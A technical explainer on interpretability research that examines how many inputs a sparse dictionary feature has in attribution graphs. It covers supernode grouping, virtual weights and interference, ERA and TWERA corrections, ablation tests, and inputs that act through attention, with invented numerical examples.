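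Splitting can also replace an input without adding one. A narrow feature sometimes takes over cases that should belong to a broad one, so a feature for American cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles. On a prompt about New York, the broad feature doesn't activate and the narrow one supplies the input. The count is still one, but someone looking for the "American cities" feature among the inputs would conclude that it played no part.

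Some features hardly split. In the sparser Gemma Scope transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, a matched neuron at layer 22 typically has two neuron features, usually one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. A neuron can't be both positive and negative on the same token, so having two features instead of one rarely adds an input.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues group split features by hand into supernodes, such as the three "Digital" features in the acronym graph. These groups vary a lot in size. In the same graph, the supernode for saying a D in the right position contains six features, while the one for saying an A contains one. A target that receives input from all of these features would have seven inputs before grouping and two after.

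The weight of an edge from a source group S to a target group T is

edge(S→T) = [sum over t in T of f_t × (sum over s in S of A′(t, s))] / [sum over t in T of f_t]

We can read A′(t, s) as the share of target t's input that comes from source s, and f_t as the share that comes from outside t's own group. The inner sum is the source group's total share of one target's input. The formula then averages over the targets, giving less weight to those driven mostly by other members of their own group.

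In a new pianist example with invented numbers, three similar features respond to "pianist", one responds to sitting down, and two similar features represent keyboard instruments. The earlier keyboard feature feeds the later one.

| Target | Three "pianist" features | "Sitting" feature | Earlier keyboard feature | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier keyboard feature | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 | 0.40 | | 1.0 |
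| Later keyboard feature | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The keyboard features have four and five inputs. With the three "pianist" features in one group and the two keyboard features in another, the edges are

pianist → keyboard = (1.0 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30) / 1.5 = 0.50

sitting → keyboard = (1.0 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20) / 1.5 ≈ 0.33

The nine edges have become two, both inputs to the keyboard group. The remaining 0.17 is input from within the group, which the graph no longer shows.

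The main objection is that another researcher could group the features differently and get a different count. Ameisen and colleagues accept that grouping is somewhat subjective. They sometimes group features that fire in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar effects or similar edges, depending on what they want to show. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, they include a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, because it plays the same role there as the other features in its group. The three "Digital" features belong together in the acronym graph, but a prompt that depended on capital letters might require separating them. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how coherent their groups are and leave readers to judge.

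### Automatic grouping

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues also tried to form supernodes automatically, by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections. No automatic method covered all the kinds of group they needed.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to a few extra prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them. Fixed rules then sort each feature by where it fires. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas", and a late-layer feature that peaks just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone can check why a feature is in its group, though the researchers still had to choose the rules and thresholds.

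For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they compared the result with a graph that a person had annotated:

| Grouping | Features used | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The automatic graph explains more by these scores, which count only grouped features, but it uses more than twenty times as many features. It also leaves out 724 of the 1,182 features in the original graph, so supernodes have few inputs partly because features were dropped, as with pruning.

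Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the groups affect the answer. They suppressed the groups for one state and its capital, amplified those for Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model switched to "Austin". It did for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups for Texas and for 38 with the hand-made ones, but never with random features. The test supports the labels in both graphs, but it can't determine how many inputs there are, because five groups worked about as well as eight.

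Birardi and Paulo developed the rules on state capitals, and the method was less reliable on other subjects. Swaps succeeded for 73% of pairs of states but 19% of pairs in a task about painters' first names, compared with about 1% for random features in both. They also describe their four feature roles as a deliberate simplification of a finer structure, so stricter rules could divide the same features into more supernodes and give each one more inputs.

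## How many inputs does a feature have across all prompts?

Each count so far comes from a graph of a single prompt. A feature can have different inputs on different prompts, so it may depend on far more features than any one graph shows. In the semicolon case study, for example, Dunefsky and colleagues found a surname feature in the seventh layer. In the first layer, it was most strongly connected to a feature for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames. If the only surname in a text is Burnett, the graph will probably show only the English one. A full list of the features that can activate the surname feature would have to combine its inputs from all texts.

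Researchers can't build a graph for every possible prompt, so they have tried to read a feature's possible inputs directly from the dictionary's weights, which are the same on every prompt.

### Virtual weights

The virtual weight between two features covers only the part of an edge that stays in the residual stream on one token, so it is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues define it for a CLT as

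V(s→t) = (sum of the source's decoder vectors) · (the target's encoder vector)

The sum covers every layer where the source writes before the target reads. Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions, and a feature at layer 3 writes (1, 0, 2) at layer 3 and (0, 1, 1) at layer 4. A feature at layer 5 reads the total, (1, 1, 3). If its encoder vector is (0.5, −1, 1), the virtual weight is 0.5 − 1 + 3 = 2.5. In a PLT, the source writes only once, so the sum has one term.

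Dunefsky and colleagues also multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives the amount each token would directly add to the feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT2-small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". They could tell it was a feature for mostly Polish surnames without running the model on any text.

Like edge weights, virtual weights are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every pair of features in different layers is connected. The 10-million-feature CLT for the 18-layer model has about 588,000 features per layer if they are evenly spread. A feature in the CLT's ninth layer then has about 4.7 million possible sources, of which roughly 41 are active on its own token in a typical prompt. Counting non-zero virtual weights therefore mostly measures the size of the dictionary.

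### Interference

Many large virtual weights have no effect, so counting only the large ones doesn't solve the problem. Features outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so they overlap (researchers call this superposition). The overlaps create connections that serve no purpose, called interference weights. In the earlier example of random vectors, a typical dot product was about 0.02, but the largest of 4.7 million would be about 0.11.

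In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found a clear example in a one-layer transformer they trained. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output raises the logit for "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight only makes the predictions worse. It does little damage because other contributions to the same logit cancel most of its effect.

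Real and interference weights can also be the same size. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network to imitate a set of connections they had chosen, so they knew which ones were real. The network had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. Each feature had about 1.6 real inputs on average, but the trained network had a virtual weight for every pair of features, or 128 per feature. The real and interference weights overlapped so much in size that no cutoff could separate them.

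In another of Olah and colleagues' toy models, two groups of features were never active together, and the weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them. One would expect this if training corrects a bad connection only when it does harm. They also trained a simpler toy model twice from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. This test would be hard to use on a large dictionary, where many features have no close match after retraining. Olah and colleagues describe all of these results as very preliminary.

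### Do features with large weights ever meet?

If two features are never active on the same token, the virtual weight between them normally has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues checked 1,000 features for such pairs on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. If they used the 10-million-feature dictionary, only about nine connections per sampled feature are above that percentile, counting both inputs and outputs, and even this small set would include connections that the model never used in the sample.

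They say this suggests interference but is not conclusive, because they may have missed the rare tokens where a connection is used. If two features are active together once in a billion tokens on average, there is an 86% chance that 150 million tokens contain no example. Large negative weights are even harder to judge, because a source that strongly inhibits a target may be the reason the two are never active together.

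Most pairs of unrelated features would never be active on the same token in a sample of this size. With 88 of 10 million features active per token, an average feature is active about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens, and two unrelated features that are each this active would coincide about 0.01 times. It is surprising, though, that some pairs with no shared tokens have very large weights.

The number of feature pairs found active together also depends on how much text is sampled. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs on GPT-2 small with 24,576 features per layer. It classed a pair as never active together if the two features were active at the same time ten times or fewer. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs met this definition in 2 million tokens, but only 86% did in 10 million. An average layer 4 feature therefore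 had fewer than 1,000 possible partners in layer 5 in the smaller sample and about 3,400 in the larger one.

Most of these partners are only weakly related to each other. Balcells and colleagues computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of features in adjacent layers. Few features had more than ten partners unless the minimum correlation for counting a partner was 0.2 or lower. They used a minimum of 0.95 to identify features that pass almost unchanged from one layer to the next, and more than half of the features had no partner at that level.

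Balcells and colleagues also found features that seem to combine exactly two earlier ones. A third-layer feature for Estonia was active almost only when two second-layer features were, one for places in the Baltic region and another for names that included Estonian ones. Each was active in at least 99.9% of the cases where the Estonia feature was. But they searched specifically for features with two such partners, so these examples don't show that two is typical. Correlation also doesn't prove that one feature activates the other. When they removed earlier features to test this, the size of the effect was only weakly related to the correlation.

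### Weighting connections by how often they are used

Ameisen and colleagues combine virtual weights with data on which features are active together. Averaging the source's direct contribution, V × a_s, over a large body of text, and counting only the tokens where the target is active, gives the expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA = V × E[a_s × 1(a_t > 0)]

Here E is the average over all tokens, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so they also define a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

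TWERA = V × E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t]

To see how the two differ, suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a "musicians" feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "keyboard instruments" feature. Both features are inactive on all but four tokens.

| Token | Musicians activation | Keyboard activation | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 0 | not counted |

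ERA = 0.5 × (6 + 2 + 0) / 1,000 = 0.004

TWERA = 0.5 × (6 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 5) / (4 + 1 + 5) = 1.3

The TWERA of 1.3 is the average amount the musicians feature adds when the keyboard feature is active, with strong activations counting for more. ERA is much smaller because it averages over the whole text. Adding another 9,000 tokens where neither feature was active would reduce ERA to a tenth of its value and leave TWERA unchanged. TWERA is therefore better for comparing the inputs of a rare feature with those of a common one.

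The next table adds two more sources. The "Swiss cantons" feature is never active together with the keyboard feature, and the "ordinary prose" feature has an activation of 50 on tokens A, B and C.

| Source | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians | 0.5 | 0.004 | 1.3 |
| Swiss cantons | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary prose | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.5 |

Both corrections remove the Swiss cantons feature, which had the largest virtual weight. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar improvement for a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. When they sorted by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense, and the most sensible ones from the original list, such as the connection with a feature for ultimate frisbee, remained.

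Olah and colleagues compared ERA, TWERA, the raw weights and frequency of use in their toy model. These measures looked much more promising for keeping the weights that matter most to the model's accuracy than for finding every real weight. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses the same toy model to test a method that learns which weights to keep as a group. This method separated the real weights from interference most cleanly, and the weights it kept gave a lower loss (prediction error) than "the true model", presumably the network with all its weights.

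### What these corrections miss

TWERA depends heavily on which features are active together and can rank a connection highly even when its virtual weight is tiny. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like this. The ordinary prose feature has a fiftieth of the musicians feature's virtual weight but more than a third of its TWERA. The ordinary prose feature does add 0.5 whenever the keyboard feature is active, so this isn't exactly an error. But an input that is nearly always present does little to explain why the keyboard feature is active on some tokens and not others.

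Averages also underrate inputs that matter only occasionally. Suppose a surname feature has 200 sources, one for each group of surnames. Each source adds 4.0 when it is active, but is active on only 0.5% of the tokens where the surname feature is, so its TWERA would be about 0.02. A source that always adds 0.05 would rank above all of them, even though it never activates the surname feature by itself. A cutoff on TWERA could therefore remove most of the union we want to count.

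Neither measure handles inhibition well. Suppose the keyboard feature would have a pre-activation of 2.0 on some token, above its threshold of 1.0, but a restaurant feature lowers it to 0.5. The keyboard feature is then inactive, so this token adds nothing to ERA or TWERA, although the restaurant feature decided the outcome. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing the target's actual activation with what it would be without the connection:

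change = JumpReLU(0.5) − JumpReLU(2.0) = 0 − 2.0 = −2.0

In their one-layer model, inhibition is important for one feature that is active mainly on line breaks in code. Its largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text, but nearly equal and opposite inputs through attention cancel them, so someone who read only those weights would completely misunderstand the feature. The weight from the line-break token itself is only weakly positive. Attention to earlier code tokens such as "public" activates the feature. Spaces and other whitespace attract similar attention, but strong negative weights from those tokens usually keep the feature inactive there.

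ERA and TWERA also leave out all inputs that arrive from other tokens through attention. These made up about 95% of the possible inputs in the earlier estimate for a ninth-layer feature on the twentieth token. One can compute a virtual weight through a particular attention head, but its effect still varies with the attention on each prompt, and every head and every chain of heads has its own weight.

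Dunefsky and colleagues used weights of this kind to study how GPT2-small completes prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They chose the eleventh-layer features whose activations varied most over 100 such prompts, then looked for the first-layer features most strongly connected to them through one tenth-layer head. The top tokens for these first-layer features included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. The weights alone were informative here, but only after earlier research and a graph of one prompt had shown which head to examine.

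### Connections between addition features

Another way to reduce interference is to study only features that are active on one narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept features active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features and at most 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 47 trillion pairs in the full dictionary.

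Most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret without correcting for co-activation. Features for the numbers in the problem feed "lookup" features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup features feed features for the sum, such as one for sums that end in 5.

The lookup features are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. If a feature took its input directly from the two numbers, its pre-activation h would satisfy

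h(1+4) + h(2+3) = h(1+3) + h(2+4)

Both sides contain the same four contributions, from 1 and 2 as first numbers and 3 and 4 as second numbers. If the threshold is zero and the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which adds up to 5. A feature that is active only for a particular sum therefore needs an intermediate step.

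A feature can have more inputs across all prompts than on any one prompt. In addition, for example, five pairs of final digits give a sum that ends in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. If the model had one lookup feature for each pair, the feature for sums ending in 5 would have five such inputs overall but only one on any single problem.

Ameisen and colleagues don't report how many inputs the addition features have. Their restriction also removes any inputs that these features receive only in other kinds of text, so it can't give a complete count even for the 2,931 features.

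### A rough count in a one-layer model

The work by Turner and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many inputs matter across all prompts. Their model has only one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a transcoder with 4,096 features. They rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. With one layer, features receive no input from other features. Each feature has 5,120 possible direct inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and the same number through each of four attention heads, or 25,600 in total. At most 162 of these can be non-zero on the twentieth token of a prompt (two direct inputs and up to 40 through each head).

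They measure a weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness estimates how much removing it would change the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × E[Var_p(c)]

Here c lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts, weighted by each token's probability. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

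About 48% of a sample of 7,765 weights were helpful on average, though many had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Few of the sampled weights are needed to keep most of the total helpful effect. In a separate test, Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights and measured the loss, which was about 3.4 nats per token before pruning. The last column below assumes the remaining weights are spread evenly.

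| Requirement | Share of weights kept | Inputs per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 90% of the helpful effect | 2.4% | 620 |
| Keep 99% of the helpful effect | 13.6% | 3,480 |
| Raise the loss by 0.07 nats | 15% | 3,840 |
| Raise the loss by 0.01 nats | 30% | 7,680 |

The true numbers for features are probably lower, because weights into features are generally less effective and less helpful than weights into logits. The first two rows also ignore how weights interact when many are removed together, and the table counts a token up to five times if it acts both directly and through all four heads. Even so, hundreds of inputs per feature seems a plausible estimate for this model, though the number again depends heavily on how much of the effect one wants to keep.

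Interference doesn't account for most of this number. In the sample, the combined effect of the harmful weights was only about 8% of that of the helpful ones, so removing them would still leave a dense model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is the problem. If the model treats all French words alike, for example, a single unit for French could replace a separate input from each word. They also note that several features in their transcoder respond to unrelated things, and each of those would need the inputs of several cleaner features.

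## Do the listed inputs really drive the feature?

Turner and colleagues could check a weight by removing it from their model and measuring the loss. The edges of an attribution graph need a similar check because they describe the local replacement model, which could work differently from the original model. The two models match on the prompt only because constants correct every error. To compare how they work, researchers have to change something and see whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

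### Ablation and constrained patching

The simplest change is ablation, which sets one feature to zero by subtracting its decoder vectors from the MLP outputs as the original model runs, to see which other features change. A PLT feature writes at one layer, so one subtraction is enough. A CLT feature writes at many layers, and subtracting every write during an ordinary run can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1.0 at layer 2 and 1.0 at layer 3, and the original MLP at layer 3 produces the second write only in response to the first. Subtracting the first write already stops the MLP from producing the second, so subtracting the second as well removes 1.0 that is no longer there.

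Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, subtract the feature's contribution from the MLP outputs recorded on the unchanged prompt, and hold the results fixed throughout the range. They recompute the MLP outputs after the range but keep attention patterns at their recorded values. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, so it includes indirect effects there, but errors can build up because it encodes and decodes features repeatedly.

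The range of layers patched affects what the experiment can show. In the first pianist example, the musicians feature at layer 3 added 3.0 to the pre-activation of the keyboard feature at layer 12. If the patch covers layers 3 to 11, nothing between the two features can respond. The pre-activation must then fall by 3.0, apart from any change in normalisation, because the experiment only repeats the sum that produced the edge.

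Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention frozen, a direct edge is almost bound to pass the test, so they can really test only indirect effects. If the graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, and the test is whether C falls as well.

### Do ablations match the graph?

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how the downstream features changed. They compared the size of each change, as a fraction of the downstream feature's original activation, with the ablated feature's influence on it over all paths in the graph. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that both measures give the same ranking. In the three graphs they plot, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

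This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the original model, but it isn't a direct test of in-degree. The patch covered the source's own layer and the next two. If the source is at layer 3, features at layers 4 to 6 can receive only direct effects, which are almost certain to appear. In a dictionary with 17 layers and evenly spread features, about a third of all pairs are this close together. The test also doesn't account for signs, so it can't show whether an input excites or inhibits its target.

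A correlation over all pairs can also be high even if some features' inputs are ranked in the wrong order. Some sources may have large effects on nearly every target, which would raise the correlation but wouldn't help identify the five inputs that matter most to a particular feature. A separate correlation for each target, using direct edge weights, would be more useful here.

*DifFRACT* ran a similar test on an image model, ablating one source at a time in the original model. Source-target pairs with about the same predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in actual effect, especially at low and intermediate influence. Ranking a feature's weaker inputs by predicted influence is therefore risky.

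Knock-on effects are clearer in case studies. For the problem 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6. This suppressed the lookup features for 6 + 9 and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the features for the sum's approximate size mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit matches 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

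These experiments test the listed inputs less strictly than an ablation would. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, and in the acronym study they chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the answer. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero didn't change the output enough. In the acronym graph, reversing the feature for saying an A in the right position had little effect, and only multiplying it by −5 made a clear difference. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanisms. If so, inputs outside the groups may contribute to the same effects.

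### When the two models respond differently

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. They made the same change in both, with attention frozen, and measured how each model's internal vectors moved. One layer later, the two movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. Let r be the length of the predicted movement divided by the length of the real one. The normalised squared error is then

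error = 1 + r² − 2 × 0.8 × r

This equals 0.4 when r is 0.6 or 1.0. So if both averages described one typical case, the predicted movement would be either 40% too short or the right length, and it would point partly in the wrong direction.

The mismatch grows with each layer. The direction gets worse gradually, but the length can become badly wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the original model rescales its vectors after a change and the replacement model doesn't. PLTs had comparable cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest PLTs it grew somewhat faster over several layers.

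The list of direct inputs is still correct, because the edges add up to the feature's pre-activation on this prompt. The mismatch is between how the dictionary's output changes and how the original MLP's output changes. Removing the musicians feature switches the keyboard feature off, so the dictionary stops writing the keyboard feature's vectors. The original MLP might still write half of them, because some of its neurons also respond to something else. The musicians feature would then be essential to the keyboard feature but only partly responsible for the computation that the keyboard feature stands for. A feature's in-degree therefore describes the dictionary accurately but doesn't show how many things the original MLP depends on.

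*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that a replacement model should respond to perturbations as the original does, and that the replacement score measures reconstruction instead. Li gives an example in which these two goals differ widely. A standard graph assumes that the same features stay active after a change. Li's "margin graph" adds the predicted changes to all pre-activations and then picks the active features again. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, this reduced the typical error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

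But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model on a subject–verb agreement task, the better predictions gave worse results. They missed the change in the model's preference for the correct verb by an average of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. In these very sparse SAEs, features that switch on or off produce too large a change when decoded. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's patch kept the old error, so the excess remained.

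### Inputs that act through attention

An attribution graph also leaves out some causes. The "Aunt Sally" graph has none of the features that made the model attend to "Sally", because attention is frozen.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover these features. An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each earlier token. The score is a product of two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one. If both tokens' residual streams are sums of features, the product expands into a sum over pairs:

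score = sum over i and j of (q_i × k_j × w_ij) + terms with biases and errors

Here q_i is the activation of feature i on the current token, k_j is the activation of feature j on the earlier token, and w_ij is a fixed weight for that head.

For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found two steps. At the first "Sally", heads attend to the title before the name and copy the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where they affected the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. These features clearly help cause the answer by directing attention, but the original graph leaves out that effect.

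The researchers had to change about 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. Freezing the other heads' attention more than halved the number they needed to change, so they suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later one takes over. Ablations that freeze attention can't detect this kind of compensation.

In another case, the listed inputs hardly distinguish two opposite features. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, a feature for plausible properties becomes active and the model answers yes. When it is asked whether a banana is red, a feature for discordant statements becomes active and the model answers no. Both features receive strong inputs from fairly generic noun features on "banana" and from some banana features. The lists differ somewhat, but not in a way that explains the answers. The important difference is in which attention heads carry the inputs.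 One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Raising a "red" feature and lowering a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

### Counting pairs of features

Attention adds inputs that come in pairs, so they don't fit into an ordinary in-degree. With "Aunt Mary Sue", where the model has to repeat "Sue" after the second "Aunt Mary", Kamath and colleagues found two separate interactions and only weak cross terms. With invented numbers, the score might be:

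| Feature on the second "Mary" | "Token after Mary" on "Sue" | "Name of aunt or uncle" on "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The total score is 3.7. Removing either the "Mary" feature or the "token after Mary" feature lowers it by 2.1. Removing both lowers it by 2.2 rather than 4.2, because the two reductions overlap by 2.0. We therefore can't give each feature its own share of the score the way we can with the edges into a feature. Kamath and colleagues call even their two-part picture a dramatic oversimplification, since several other kinds of pair also contribute.

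If 50 features are active on each token, and each side also has a bias and an error term, one attention head's score for a single pair of tokens has 52 × 52 = 2,704 pairwise terms. The head then turns its scores into shares that sum to 1, so a low score on another token can matter as much as a high score on this one. Across 20 tokens, that makes about 54,000 terms.

Several heads can also carry the same edge. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) measured this with CLTs on GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it took more than 40 heads to account for 80% of the connection from the "large" features to the answer "small". At 2,704 terms per head, explaining why those heads attended from one token to the other would involve over 100,000 terms. Most of these terms are probably tiny, as with ordinary edges, but Kamath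 and colleagues don't report how many pairs it takes to reach a given share of a score.

Draye and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further to use as little attention as possible. It needed only five heads for the same connection. Across ten pruned graphs, it took on average 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model to account for 90% of an edge, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads.

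Finding the heads behind an edge is hard because information can pass through several in a row. GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, and at each layer information can pass through one of them or stay in the residual stream. Two features six layers apart therefore have 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, possible routes between them, even ignoring the choice of tokens along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head in a row, but edges that go through an MLP are no longer linear. Adding attention this way also changes which direct inputs a feature has.

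Another approach is to simplify attention before counting its inputs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs of a two-layer model with sparse units. It recovers a clear graph for induction, the kind of repetition in the "Aunt Sally" example, but the model was too limited to show much else. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. If a few of these parts could explain most attention scores, a reader wouldn't need to check thousands of feature pairs.

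### Inactive features

An inactive feature has an edge weight of zero, but its inactivity can still matter. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features in Haiku. The next table uses invented numbers and a threshold of zero to show how this could affect a later feature for naming a sport.

| | "Michael Batkin" (unknown) | "Michael Jordan" (known) |
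|---|---|---|
| Other input to "can't answer" | +6 | +6 |
| Input from "known person" | 0 | −8 |
| Activation of "can't answer" | 6 | 0 |
| Effect on "name a sport" (path weight −0.5) | −3 | 0 |

On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" feature is inactive, so the graph has no node for it and no path from "known person" through it to "name a sport". But without "known person", "can't answer" would become active and lower "name a sport" by 3. Listing every edge into "name a sport", however small, wouldn't show this effect.

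In the ablation test, a case like this would appear as a pair with little influence but a large effect. Ameisen and colleagues saw relatively few such pairs, which suggests that these cases were uncommon in the graphs they plotted. But those prompts may not be typical, and with hallucination, the inactive feature is what one wants to explain.

A researcher can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but the dictionary has millions of features. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown names. They also suggest looking for features that a single ablation would activate. Li's margin graph does something similar in SAEs. Of the features it predicted would switch on after an ablation, 80% to 90% did, and it correctly predicted 82% to 92% of all the features that switched on. The list of candidates could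 still be long, since most ablations in those SAEs changed which features were active. Lindsey and colleagues describe how to find the important suppressive edges as an open question, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find inhibitory effects on attention.

### Removing many inputs at once

Ablating one feature at a time can't show whether many weak inputs matter together. It can also miss strong inputs that substitute for each other. Balcells and colleagues note that if either of two earlier features is enough to activate a later one, removing just one of them may seem to have no effect.

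In the local replacement model, removing many inputs subtracts their signed edge weights from the target's pre-activation. The original model may respond differently to such a large change. For example, removing many features could make the residual stream 20% shorter, and normalisation would then scale up everything that remained by a factor of 1.25. A strong input of 1.0 would become 1.25 even if the feature it came from didn't change. Many other features could also cross their thresholds.

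Li tested how well the graphs predict the effect of removing several features at once. In SAEs trained for the study, with 32 active features per token, the margin graph's typical error was 0.050 for one feature, 0.287 for two and 0.458 for 16, compared with 0.551 for 16 in the standard graph. In the public Pythia-70M pair, where only 16 features are active, removing all of them gave errors of 0.670 for the margin graph and 0.631 for the standard one. Averaging the derivatives along the whole change, then picking the active features again, reduced the error to 0.124 or less. So joint ablations are predictable with more computation, but a single set of edge weights predicts them poorly. The features Li removed were a large part of everything active on the token, and removing only weak inputs might be a much smaller change.

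A more direct test would keep only a feature's top inputs, remove the rest and measure the feature's activation. The ablations by Ameisen and colleagues, Li and *DifFRACT* instead remove chosen features and leave the others in place. Draye and colleagues ran a keep-only test, but they kept attention heads instead of features and measured the effect on the model's answer. They ranked GPT-2's heads by their individual effects, kept the top ones and replaced the outputs of all the others. On a task of copying a string of letters, keeping 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer took 61 heads in the ordinary model and nine in the version with sparse attention.

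The same procedure could work for features. A researcher would keep only the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 inputs to each target in a sample and record how much of the target's original activation remained. Running the test in both the local replacement model and the original model would show where the dictionary's predictions differ from the model's actual behavior. Running it with and without frozen attention would show how much the missing attention inputs matter.

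The result would depend on what replaces the removed inputs. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and each component's average value, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. Suppose again that a feature has 5 strong inputs of 1.0, 500 weak inputs of 0.01 and a threshold of 6. Setting the weak inputs to zero leaves a sum of 5, so the feature switches off. If the weak inputs are nearly the same on every prompt, replacing them with their averages keeps the sum near 10 and the feature stays active. The feature then needs the weak inputs only as a constant, and the five strong inputs could be the only ones that explain why it is active on one prompt and inactive on another.

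## Can features be trained to depend on few inputs?

A researcher could train features to have few inputs instead of testing whether those 500 weak inputs matter. Ordinary training doesn't penalize connections and may even encourage them. If a small input from a 301st earlier feature helps a feature activate at slightly better moments, the reconstruction improves without adding to the penalty.

Some researchers have looked for sparse connections inside a fixed model by fitting or training the dictionary differently. Others have changed the model itself so that it has fewer connections.

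### Fitting sparse linear maps

An early attempt, from 2023, used ordinary regression. The researchers took two SAEs for each layer of Pythia-70M, one on the residual stream before the MLP and one on the MLP's output. They then predicted the later features' activations F₂ from the earlier features' activations F₁ on the same token, using a matrix of weights W:

loss = mean squared error between F₂ and W F₁ + α × (sum of all |W_ij|)

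Each row of W lists the inputs to one later feature. The second term penalizes each weight in proportion to its size, so training pushes most weights towards zero.

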